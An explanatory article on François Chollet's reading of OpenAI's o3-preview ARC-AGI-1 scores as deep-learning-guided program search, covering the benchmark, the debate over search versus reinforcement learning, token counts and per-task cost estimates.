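# François Chollet's reading of o3 as deep-learning-guided program search

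## The ARC test and o3's December 2024 scores

François Chollet, an AI researcher who wrote the deep-learning library Keras, published a set of grid puzzles in 2019 as a test of machine intelligence. On 20 December 2024 he reported that a preview of OpenAI's new model, o3, had scored 75.7% on unpublished puzzles from this family, and 87.5% with far more computation. His report, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), called this "a genuine breakthrough" and attributed it to a search through possible lines of reasoning, guided by a language model. ARC Prize, the competition that Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop had launched that June, later named the tested version o3-preview, because OpenAI never released it and in April 2025 began selling a different model as o3.

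Chollet's praise was news because he had argued for years that larger language models would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the breadth of human ability. In June 2024 the podcaster Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, asked him what it would mean if the biggest model reached 80% on the puzzles within a year. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that this would happen. He called language models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI and thought OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years by ending open publication and drawing everyone into the same line of work. He said he would change his mind if he saw enough cases in which a model adapted on the fly to a task unlike anything in its training data.

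Six months later he wrote that o3 could do this, but he kept his view of scaling. He argued that nobody could have got these results by putting more compute into GPT-4, and that the scores therefore showed that progress needed new ideas.

### What an ARC task looks like

The puzzles form the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI-1. Each task has a few example pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output, plus a test input with no output. The solver has to find the rule that turns every input into its output, then build the missing grid with every cell correct. According to Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), tasks have 3.3 example pairs on average, and grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours.

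Here is a cut-down version of a task from that paper, with 0 for an empty cell, 1 for blue and 2 for red:

```
Example 1    2 0 0 0 1     →    0 0 0 2 1

Example 2    0 1 0              0 1 0
             0 0 0         →    0 2 0
             0 0 0              0 0 0
             0 2 0              0 0 0

Test         1 0 0 0 0 2   →    ?
```

The first pair fits several rules, such as the red cell always moving three places to the right. The second pair excludes that rule, because its red cell moves two places up. In both pairs the red cell moves towards the blue cell and stops when they touch, so the answer to the test is 1 2 0 0 0 0. Chollet originally gave solvers three attempts at each test grid, to allow for slips and for puzzles with more than one reasonable reading, but ARC Prize allows two.

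The ARC tasks require no schooling. Chollet limited them to what psychologists call Core Knowledge: that objects persist, can touch and can be counted, and that shapes have symmetries and insides. He made each task by hand and made each one different, so that no stored answer would fit. People find most of them manageable. The average person is usually said to solve about 85%, but the computer scientist Mitchell (2024) points out in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that this figure comes from the training tasks, which are easier than those in the test sets.

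A language model also receives the puzzles as nested lists of digits, which are harder to read than the version people get. *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024) prints a task in this format and suggests that most humans could not solve it that way.

### Skill and fluid intelligence

Chollet built the test around the definition of intelligence in his 2019 paper, which is how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how much the tasks differ from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

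He gives a formula for the last of these quantities, the generalisation difficulty of a task. Let *H*(*s*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *s*, and *H*(*s* | *t*) the length of the shortest program that produces *s* with *t* as its input. Then

generalisation difficulty = *H*(test solution | practice solution) / *H*(test solution)

The practice solution is the shortest program that gets every practice example right, and the test solution is the shortest one that does well enough on the test. The ratio lies between 0 and 1. If the puzzle above had only its first pair, "move red three places right" would be a perfect practice solution, but someone would have to rewrite much of it to solve the test. If it worked on the test unchanged, the difficulty would be zero.

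Skill is how well a system does a task, however it acquired the ability. A chess program is very skilled at chess but can do nothing else. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. To show the difference, Chollet told Patel about the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed at nine, although the procedure is the same.

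An ARC score is the share of tasks solved, which is a measure of skill. Chollet concedes that the benchmark does not quantify generalisation difficulty. A high score, including o3's, is evidence of intelligence in his sense only to the extent that the tasks were new to the solver and the result did not come from heavy practice.

### Programs, chains of thought and samples

Before o3, Chollet's favoured approach to ARC was program search. A computer starts with a small vocabulary of operations, such as "find the red object", "move one step" and "repeat until touching", and combines them into candidate programs. It runs each candidate on the example inputs and checks whether the outputs match exactly, so two or three examples are enough. "Move red three places right" passes the first pair above but fails the second, so the computer drops it. "Move red towards blue until they touch" passes both,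 so the computer runs it on the test grid.

The weakness is the number of candidate programs. With 50 operations, there are more than 300 million five-step programs. In deep-learning-guided program search, a neural network proposes which programs to try, so the computer doesn't have to try them all. Chollet told Patel in June 2024 that this kind of approach would solve ARC, and people had already built rough versions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes one by Ryan Greenblatt, who had the language model GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each task and checked them against the examples. His method scored 43%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o on its own.

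OpenAI's o-series models, beginning with o1, write a chain of thought in ordinary text before answering. In it, a model might note that the red cell moved right, look at the second pair, and abandon its first idea. One complete attempt, from the puzzle to a finished grid, is called a sample. Samples of the same puzzle can differ because the model picks its words partly at random. One way to settle on an answer is majority voting, which means taking many samples and submitting the most common result. Longer chains and additional samples both use more test-time compute, which is the computation used to solve a task rather than to train the model.

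### The test and the scores

ARC Prize tested o3-preview on two sets of tasks. The semi-private set has 100 tasks that ARC Prize has never published, although a company whose model takes the test could in principle see them when its servers receive them. The public evaluation set has 400 tasks that anyone can download. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize used two settings, 6 samples per task and 1,024 samples per task. The second setting used roughly 172 times as much compute as the first. Mitchell understood the samples to be independent runs on the same prompt, with the answer chosen by majority vote.

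| Task set | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 82.8% | 91.5% |

The fractional scores arise because some tasks have more than one test grid. With only a hundred tasks, the 75.7% score has a standard error of about four percentage points. Scores on the public set may be higher because solutions leaked into the training data, or only because those tasks are easier. Other models show a similar gap. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 21% on the public set and 14% on the semi-private one.

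No language model on its own had come close. ARC Prize reports that scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, even as models grew larger. The o1 models did better, and ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) shows that their scores rose with the amount of reasoning allowed.

| System | Score | Task set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | semi-private |
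| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | semi-private |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 18% | semi-private |
| o1, low / medium / high effort | 20.5% / 31% / 35% | semi-private |
| Winner of the 2024 Kaggle contest | 53.5% | private |
| Berman's program-writing system | 53.6% | semi-private |
| o3-preview, 6 / 1,024 samples | 75.7% / 87.5% | semi-private |

Knoop's own list, reprinted in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, also includes o1 pro, a more expensive version of o1, which scored about 50%. o3-preview still scored much higher. As recently as September 2024, ARC Prize had judged that o1 only moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, and that AGI needed new ideas.

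o3's scores were a much bigger jump for general-purpose language models than for ARC solvers as a whole, because systems built specially for ARC were already scoring well. The 2024 contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, used a fully private task set and required programs to run offline within 12 hours. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, put the best score there at 55.5%, from an entry that was not eligible for the prize. Two days before the o3 announcement, ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that Jeremy Berman had scored 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. His system had the model write up to 500 Python functions per task, tested them on the example pairs and used the best to generate new ones. Chollet's o3 report also mentions that a large ensemble of the low-compute Kaggle programs could reach 81% on the private set, which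 is higher than o3-preview's six-sample score on the set used to test it.

### The training caveat

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 of 400 tasks, which are separate from those used for scoring. OpenAI shared no further details, and ARC Prize did not test a version without this training, so nobody outside the company could tell how much it had raised the model's scores.

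Training o3 on ARC tasks was not cheating, because Chollet's 2019 paper assumes that every solver has access to the training tasks, and none of them recurs in the test sets. Rival entrants trained on far more tasks. A team from MIT and Cornell, which scored 47.5% on the semi-private set, had used 400,000 synthetic ones. But the training does make o3 harder to compare with GPT-4o and o1, since Knoop's list marks only the o3 scores as "tuned". It also means that o3 did not meet the standard Chollet had set in June, when he told Patel that he wanted to see 80% from a model whose developers had not tried to anticipate the test in training.

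Three hundred puzzles are far fewer than the millions Chollet was worried about. They probably taught the model the format and the usual kinds of rule more than any particular answer, though that is a guess. OpenAI said that it had not trained the released o3 directly on ARC, but that model's results can't confirm the guess because it is a different model with less test-time compute. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists both differences.

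### Why Chollet said o3 was not AGI

On the day of the announcement, some people asked whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and Chollet said no. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* (Goldman, 2024) quotes his post, which called o3 a "big milestone" toward AGI but said it still could not solve a "fair number" of simple tasks. With 1,024 samples, o3 had missed about 9% of the public set, including puzzles that people find easy, and he took this as a sign that it differs fundamentally from human intelligence. He also expected o3 to score much lower on a harder version of the benchmark, which was then in preparation.

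One of the o3 failures Chollet published shows single blue squares and some coloured rectangles. The model did not solve it with thousands of dollars' worth of computation, but Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, saw at once that the rule was to draw a line between the blue squares and turn blue every rectangle that the line crosses.

Failures like this may be weaker evidence about reasoning than Chollet supposed. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the AI researcher Bober-Irizar (2024) sorted the public tasks by the total number of cells in their example grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks but struggled above about 512 cells, while o3 did not struggle until perhaps 4,096. People's success rates hardly depended on size. In several cases o3 clearly applied the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of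 the wrong dimensions.

He then took 39 tasks that o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had solved on the first try, and doubled every row and column. The rules stayed essentially the same, yet o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. Most ARC tasks have around 1,024 cells, just above the size at which the older models began to fail. A model that could handle somewhat larger grids would therefore solve many more tasks, even if its reasoning had improved only a little. Bober-Irizar concluded that ARC may have understated the reasoning of the earlier models and overstated the gain from o3. He had no access to o3 and couldn't run the enlargement test on it, so the size of this effect in the December scores remains unknown.

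## Did o3 search for programs?

Better handling of large grids may account for some of o3's gain, but Chollet thought the model was also doing something new. His ARC Prize report explains the scores with a theory of how language models work and a guess about what o3 adds. OpenAI had not described how the model worked, and Chollet wrote that "we can only speculate" about it.

### Chollet's argument

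Chollet pictures models like GPT-4o, which answer without a long chain of thought, as stores of millions of small "vector programs". These are procedures the model has learned from human writing and holds as patterns of numbers rather than lines of code. A prompt retrieves one of these programs, and the model runs it on the prompt's contents. The Caesar cipher fits this picture, since a model could have a program for a shift of three but none for a shift of nine.

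With the right training data, a model of this kind can become good at almost anything, but Chollet says it can't handle a task it has no program for. He points to ARC, where GPT-4o scored 5%, far below the roughly 50% that brute-force enumeration of programs had reached years earlier.

Solving a new task, he argues, requires a stock of reusable programs and a way to combine them into one that fits the task. Language models had more than enough programs but could not combine them. In the puzzle with the red and blue cells, a model might well have separate programs for finding a coloured cell, moving it in a line and detecting when two cells touch, but it would still have to put them together in the right order.

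In Chollet's view, o3 searches through possible chains of thought to find a good one. Each chain is a new program, a list of instructions in ordinary language that the model can carry out. The language model proposes the chains, and "some kind of evaluator model" presumably judges which are promising. That is why he called o3 a form of deep-learning-guided program search.

Chollet thought o3 might work like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible moves and concentrates on the branches that look best. A neural network proposes moves to try and estimates which side is winning in the resulting positions. In an ARC puzzle, one branch might begin with "red always moves right" and another with "red moves towards blue". An evaluator would score both unfinished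 chains of thought, and the system would extend the better one.

Chollet's main evidence was the amount of text o3 produced. A single task could take tens of millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. He attributed this to a search that had to explore an enormous number of paths and often backtrack.

### Where o3 fell short of his ideal

Even on this reading, o3 differed somewhat from the program search that Chollet had been recommending, because its programs are sentences. Greenblatt's system could run its Python programs on the example grids and check the outputs. A computer can't run a sentence that way, so o3 would need another model to judge its programs, and Chollet expected such judgements to go wrong on unfamiliar tasks. His own work has stayed with programs that a computer can run. Ndea, the company he founded with Knoop, works on symbolic program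 synthesis, which means generating such programs automatically.

Plain-language programs can be given a hard check that the design Chollet imagined lacks. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system by Berman that writes candidate solutions in ordinary language and revises them until they give the right output for every example pair. Something still has to interpret the sentences, but the examples supply the correct grids, so the check doesn't rely on a model's evaluation of the rule.

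o3 could also check its own work when it had the tools. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI describes an early o3 model that wrote a slow, simple program for a coding problem and compared its outputs with those of its faster solution. The model picked up this habit in training, without engineers designing it. But those were coding problems. ARC Prize's report mentions no code execution on the ARC tasks, so Chollet's point may well hold for the December test.

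His other reservation was that o3 depended on chains of thought written or labelled by human experts, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. This objection has held up less well. In January 2025 DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1 and R1-Zero. R1's training included labelled chains of thought, but R1-Zero's used only reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

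ARC Prize tested R1-Zero and R1 on the semi-private set. R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 15.8%, a difference of about two tasks, although R1-Zero used nearly twice as many tokens. ARC Prize concluded that models can learn to reason without human labels where a computer can verify the answers, but still need those labels to reason well across a wider range of subjects. It expected that a scaled-up R1-Zero could beat ARC-AGI-1 without human labels.

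R1-Zero's 14% is far below o3's 75.7%, and R1-Zero, unlike AlphaZero, began with training on human data, in its case human writing. But Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) quotes OpenAI as saying that its own models could do better by generating and refining their own chains of thought than by learning from ones people had written. Human labels may have helped o3, but there is little reason to think its method required them.

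### One model and a lot of reinforcement learning

Nathan Lambert, who works at the Allen Institute for AI and writes the newsletter Interconnects, once believed something close to Chollet's hypothesis. When o1 came out, he thought it searched at test time with a verifier that checked each step. He retracted this in Interconnects a few weeks before the o3 announcement. In his view, the search happens during training, when reinforcement learning tries many ways of reasoning and keeps those that earn a reward. The finished model just writes one long chain of reasoning, a token at a time.

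OpenAI had published a graph on which o1's accuracy rose with test-time compute, and many readers took it as a sign that o1 ran a search whose size could be adjusted. Lambert pointed out that an easier way to get such a graph was to sample many answers, group them by length and plot the accuracy of each group.

He made the same case about o3. In Interconnects he called the comparison with tree search misguided but understandable, and said there was no evidence "other than hearsay" that OpenAI had added tree search. Only three months separated o3 from o1, so he thought the simplest explanation was that o3 used the same method on a larger scale.

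Nat McAleese, who had better information as a researcher at OpenAI, posted on the day of the announcement that o1 was "just an LLM trained with RL" and that further scaling of this training powered o3, according to a VentureBeat article reprinted as Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* also reports a comparison with AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, but the similarity is that both were trained towards a clear goal, not that both look ahead as AlphaGo does during play.

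McAleese's post is the best public evidence about o3's design, and it counts heavily against a separate evaluator steering the chain of thought. But the post is very short, and it describes the model without covering what OpenAI did with the 1,024 samples after the model produced them.

Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind objected to search as such. He called its combination with current reinforcement learning a "dead end", again according to Kowatek. His lecture slides, Zhou (2025), in *LLM Reasoning*, give an example of what he prefers. The problem is to make 2025 from the numbers 1 to 10, using each once, with only addition and multiplication. A classic program would try huge numbers of combinations. Google's Gemini 2.0 noted in its chain of thought that 2025 is 45 squared, which suggested making 45 twice. Its answer leaves out the 6, so it doesn't strictly solve the problem, but it shows the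 shortcut:

(10 × 4 + 5) × (9 × 3 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1) = 45 × 45 = 2025

This argument is about how to build reasoning models, and Zhou, at a rival company, had no inside knowledge of o3. The evidence on whether tree search helps such models is mixed, so "dead end" was too strong. DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search and reported it as an unsuccessful attempt in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Text branches in far more ways than a chess game does, and the search relies at every step on a second model's estimate of how promising the text is. But *DeepSearch* (2025) used tree search in training a small model and reached an average of 62.95% across mathematics benchmarks, a record for models of its size, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours.

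### Fifty-six thousand tokens per sample

ARC Prize's figures allow a check on Chollet's inference from the sheer amount of text. Dividing the total tokens by the number of tasks and samples gives, for the two semi-private runs:

33.5 million / (100 × 6) ≈ 55,800

5.7 billion / (100 × 1,024) ≈ 55,700

The samples were equally long in both runs, so the additional compute went into generating more of them. The tens of millions of tokens per task come from 1,024 samples of about 56,000 tokens each. Lambert did the same calculation and saw no need for an extra search element to explain the total. Each sample was still long for the time. In ARC Prize's R1 analysis, o1 at its highest effort averaged 22,000 tokens per task.

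The public set is less tidy.

| Task set | Samples per task | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 6 | 33.5 million | 55,800 |
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 55,700 |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 6 | 111 million | 46,300 |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | 23,200 |

Easier tasks could explain why samples are shorter on the public set, but not why their length halves between the two public runs. The lengths would match almost exactly if the larger run had taken 512 samples per task instead of the 1,024 that ARC Prize lists, but that is only a guess from the arithmetic.

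An average length also doesn't show what happens inside a sample. Fifty-six thousand tokens could be one continuous chain, or several shorter branches that an evaluator pruned. ARC Prize's timings don't settle which. It gives 1.3 minutes per task for six samples and 13.8 minutes for 1,024. If all the samples for a task ran at the same time, each produced over 700 tokens a second in the first run and under 70 in the second. The higher speed could mean that each sample contained parallel branches, or that the reported time was averaged over several tasks running at once.

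The totals also don't show how OpenAI picked the answers. Lambert inferred majority voting from reports that o1 pro worked that way, but OpenAI had other methods. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition with one sample each, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000. The company therefore had a kind of evaluator model before o3. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that, for a programming contest, OpenAI took 1,024 samples from o3 per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most compute.

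The method of choosing among samples could matter a great deal even with six of them. Suppose that each sample had a 21% chance of solving any given task. The chance that at least one of six was right would be 1 − 0.79⁶, or about 76%, which is o3's score. A perfect evaluator would reach that score by picking the right answer whenever there was one, while a vote would pick it only when right answers outnumbered any single wrong one. This is an extreme case, because real tasks differ in difficulty, and the same assumption would predict a score of 100% with 1,024 samples. But it shows why we can't use the scores alone to distinguish a strong reasoner from a weaker one with a good evaluator.

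### Three meanings of "search"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "search" for three different procedures. In explicit tree search, a system outside the language model branches the reasoning, scores unfinished chains and decides which to continue. In sampling with voting, the model writes complete chains independently and the system compares only their answers. Within a single chain, a model can also try an idea and backtrack when it fails, guided only by the text it has already written.

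Lambert and McAleese deny that o3 used explicit tree search, and the public evidence favours them. In April 2025 ARC Prize still thought o3 might be doing something beyond generating a single chain of thought, because the released version had scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort, while typical single-chain systems levelled off at around 30%. ARC Prize suggested "advanced sampling" as one possible reason, but called this speculative too.

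Nobody disputes that o3-preview took many samples. Even Zhou, who dislikes search, recommends majority voting. But this is a weak form of program search, because the mistakes in one sample don't inform another. We also can't infer much about the mechanism from scores that improve with more samples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* had noted that accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of programs in Greenblatt's system, and that brute-force search produces similar curves.

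Chollet's idea fits best with what OpenAI has said if the search consists of trying and backtracking inside a chain of thought. OpenAI wrote that o1 learns to correct its mistakes and to change its approach when the current one isn't working. *o1 a technical primer* calls this implicit search, which the model learns through reinforcement learning without an explicit search algorithm. On this view, Lambert is right about the mechanism, but Chollet may still be right that the model looks for a program.

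ARC Prize moved in this direction too. Its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025), is about refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly proposes a solution, checks it and uses the feedback to improve it. The loop may run outside the model, as in Berman's system, but ARC Prize also sees signs of it in the reasoning of commercial models. In one excerpt, QwQ 32B's reasoning suggests that each input row might appear three times in the output, then stops at the third output row and starts to reconsider.

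Longer chains leave more room for exploration. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 reasoning tokens, while its more expensive Deep Think mode used 138,000 to solve the same task. ARC Prize interprets the longer text as a longer program with more exploration and verification, though it doesn't say whether the 138,000 tokens came from one chain or several. Since 96 tokens were enough to solve the task, nearly all of that exploration was unnecessary.

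When ARC Prize tested the released o3, the answers that took longest were more often wrong, probably because the model spent longer on harder tasks. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) examined the reasoning of several leading models and found invalid steps and repeated exploration. It concluded that the models wander instead of exploring systematically, which works on simple problems but breaks down sharply on complex ones. This wandering, if it counts as search, is much less orderly than going through a list of candidate programs.

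The closest match to Chollet's picture came almost two years later, from another model. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described how Astra played small games whose rules and goals it had to work out. Astra wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a symbolic shorthand for tracking the state of a game and planning moves. ARC Prize considered this less than a full programming language and had seen similar behaviour in other models. In the R1 analysis, ARC Prize had already suggested that reinforcement learning could lead a model to invent such a notation.

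Astra's notes resemble programs much more than ordinary prose does. A game also provides the check that Chollet found missing in o3, because a wrong rule leads to a wrong prediction about the next move. This makes his general idea more plausible, but it can't show that o3-preview worked this way on static puzzles in 2024.

### What would refute the broad reading

Chollet's claim, without the tree search and the evaluator, is that o3 puts together a new program for each task in its chain of thought. This version is hard to refute. Chollet and colleagues write that a chain of thought can be interpreted as a natural-language program. If every chain counts as a program and every change of approach as search, then any reasoning model that solves a puzzle confirms the theory, so the theory needs predictions that could fail.

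Chollet's reading should predict, for example, that the written rule controls the answer. A researcher could interrupt a chain of thought after the model has written "stop when they touch", change this to "stop one cell short" and let the model continue. The model might check the altered rule against the examples and repair it, which would also fit the reading. But if it produced the grid that the original rule gives, with no sign that it had detected the change, the text would not be the program, and something else in the network would be producing the answer.

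The theory would also be weaker if the discarded ideas didn't matter. If o3 nearly always succeeded with the first rule it wrote down, it would be retrieving a program, not searching for one. Gemini's 96-token solution looks rather like retrieval. The strongest evidence against the theory would be a model that could handle two operations separately but regularly failed when a puzzle required both, because Chollet's explanation depends on o3 being able to recombine what it has learned.

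Outsiders can't run these tests on the unreleased o3-preview, and OpenAI's policy since o1 had been to show users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. ARC Prize published o3's attempts at the public tasks, but a finished grid doesn't show how many rules the model tried before choosing one.

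## What each task cost and why Chollet cared

Outsiders could not read o3-preview's reasoning, but ARC Prize published its token counts, which give a rough idea of the cost. Chollet considered the cost part of the result because his 2019 definition treats intelligence as a kind of efficiency. A computer that runs through every five-step program may eventually find one that fits the examples without understanding anything. The more attempts a system needs, the weaker the evidence that it can infer the rule.

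The same o3 model scored 75.7% or 87.5% depending on how many samples it took. In its report on those scores, ARC Prize required efficiency to be reported alongside accuracy, with cost per task as a first approximation. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from June 2025, says developers can "buy" extra accuracy and dismisses scores without costs as "marketing, not science".

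Chollet also compared o3's cost with a person's. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task, and he added that their brains used "mere cents" of energy. By ARC Prize's current estimate, o3-preview cost about $27 per task with 6 samples and $4,560 with 1,024.

"Mere cents" overstates the cost of the energy a person uses on a task. In its analysis of GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize assumed that a brain uses 20 watts and that electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) wrote that his ten-year-old child could solve these puzzles in about four minutes. At ARC Prize's rates, the energy for that would cost less than three hundredths of a cent. But the $5 pays for a person's time, and OpenAI's prices cover much more than electricity. A fair comparison uses either price or energy for both the person and the model.

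The cost of having a person do a task also varies. For the games in ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize paid testers $115 per 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

### Three prices for the same tokens

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so it had no price of its own. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the price of another OpenAI model, and has changed its choice of model twice. For the 6-sample run, the current calculation is

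33.5 million tokens × $80 per million ÷ 100 tasks = $26.80 per task

The token counts were the same each time.

| Price taken from | In use from | Per million tokens | Per task, 6 samples | Per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro | March 2025 | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro | December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

According to Ord, the first change came because ARC Prize noticed that its estimate was only a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o1-pro, a weaker model. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* said the revised results looked "slightly less impressive".

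Ord was also less impressed by o3 at $200 per task than at $20. At the lower price, it had seemed to break away from the o1 models' trend, in which each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the cost. At $200 it was barely above the trend, and he thought its training on ARC tasks could easily explain the difference. The later change to $27 undermines most of this argument because it puts o3 nearly back where it started on the chart. The training could still account for some of the gain, but the price is no longer strong evidence that it did.

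The o1-pro estimate was probably much too high. Willison (2025) noted in May that o1-pro cost 15 times as much as the released o3, which implies about $40 per million tokens for o3. At that price, o3-preview would have cost $13 per task with 6 samples and $2,280 with 1,024. ARC Prize had said in March that it would update its figures when o3's official price came out, but it eventually used the price of o3-pro.

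Using a "pro" price may also count some of the work twice. o1 pro reportedly votes among several samples, and if its high price per token already covers the samples customers don't see, multiplying that price by a token count that includes every sample would overstate the cost. OpenAI hasn't explained how it sets these prices, so this error is only a possibility.

One row of ARC Prize's table seems not to have been changed in the last update. It lists the 6-sample run on the 400 public tasks at $66,772, or $167 per task, which matches the run's 111 million tokens at the old price of $600 per million. At $80 per million, the run would cost $8,880, or about $22 per task. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but the listed figure would make the run six times as expensive per task as the one on the harder semi-private set.

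ARC Prize had originally put the cost of the same run at $6,677. Willison multiplied this by 172 to estimate the cost of the larger public run, and got $1,148,444. The published token count gives $570,000 at the same price per token, because the samples in that run were about half as long.

The estimates also affected which scores people saw, because ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. After the March revision, Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* noted that the 1,024-sample result was missing. Ord took the limit to be $10,000 per task, which would explain why the 6-sample result stayed. If the limit applied to the whole run, that result should have been removed too, since 100 tasks at $201 each cost about $20,000.

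### What 172 times the compute bought

The larger semi-private run used 172 times as much compute, a little more than seven doublings, and scored 11.8 percentage points higher, or about 1.6 points per doubling. At the current estimate, it cost $453,000 more and solved about 12 more tasks, or roughly $38,000 for each additional task. The share of unsolved tasks fell from 24.3% to 12.5%, which Chollet took as evidence that more compute still helped on new tasks.

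Sampling accounts for much less of the gap between o1 and o3. At its highest effort, o1 scored 35% with about 22,000 tokens per task. With 6 samples, o3-preview used about 335,000 and scored 75.7%. That is 15 times as many tokens for a gain of about 41 points, or more than 10 points per doubling. Something besides the amount of text must have improved, which supports Chollet's statement that o3's scores did not come just from brute force. But part of the improvement may have come from the training on ARC tasks.

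Ord's strongest complaint was about the 1,024-sample run, in which he calculated that o3 wrote about 137 pages per attempt and 43 million words per task, nearly as much as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He called this "not how intelligence solves the puzzle". The complaint is fair for that run but much weaker for the smaller one. The smaller run reached most of that score with about 820 pages per task, which is still a lot of text for a puzzle a child can do in minutes.

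Some of the extra reasoning was wasted. When ARC Prize compared two effort settings of the released o3 on the same tasks, the high setting consistently used more tokens than the medium one to reach the same answers. Using extra compute only on the puzzles that need it would be more efficient, but a system first has to identify those puzzles.

### Does a high cost count against o3?

Price is a poor measure of computation. The cost estimate for o3 rose tenfold in March 2025, although the model had done no additional work. Token counts are unaffected by price changes, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Price per token can also mislead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) explains that GPT-5.2 cost more per token than GPT-5.1 but less for a given quality of work, because it needed fewer tokens. Cost per task at least reflects both the price per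 token and the number of tokens used.

A more basic objection is that an expensive system can still be intelligent. Under Chollet's 2019 definition, intelligence depends on how much knowledge and practice a system needs to acquire a skill, not how much electricity it uses. All solvers of an ARC puzzle see the same few examples, so cost per task can't show which solver learns the most from them.

ARC-AGI-3 separates the two kinds of efficiency, because a player must gather its own experience by making moves. In one setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It learned the games quickly by this measure, but its run on the semi-private games at the same setting cost $17,332. In a simpler setup, running Astra cost $49,791 with reasoning turned off and $26,098 at the maximum setting, where it also scored higher, so more reasoning about each game apparently saved money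 overall.

o3's cost limits how strongly its 87.5% score supports a claim of intelligence, though it doesn't show that o3 lacked intelligence. A system that needs a thousand attempts may be making up for weak judgement by trying many times.

### How fast the cost fell

Chollet predicted that performance for a given cost would improve dramatically over the following "months and years", and he advised readers to plan for o3's abilities to become competitive with human work fairly soon. Others told Ord the same thing, but when he checked in April 2025, the estimated price had risen tenfold.

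The models OpenAI sold in the first half of 2025 were cheaper than o3-preview but worse at ARC. The released o3 scored 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.50 per task. The o3-pro model cost about eight times as much, at $4.16 per task, but scored slightly lower, at 59.3%. When GPT-5 came out that August, o3-preview still had the top score by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*.

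*Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 75% for $0.49 per task. That score nearly matches o3-preview's 6-sample result, and the price is a tenth of what ARC Prize had paid people. For that level of accuracy, Chollet's forecast came true in eleven months.

Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the 1,024-sample score the same month, scoring 87.5% at an estimated $44.26 per task, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. In December, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at less than $12 per task. Thinking Machines' model Inkling scored 79.5% at $0.30 per task in July 2026.

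| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 (estimate) |
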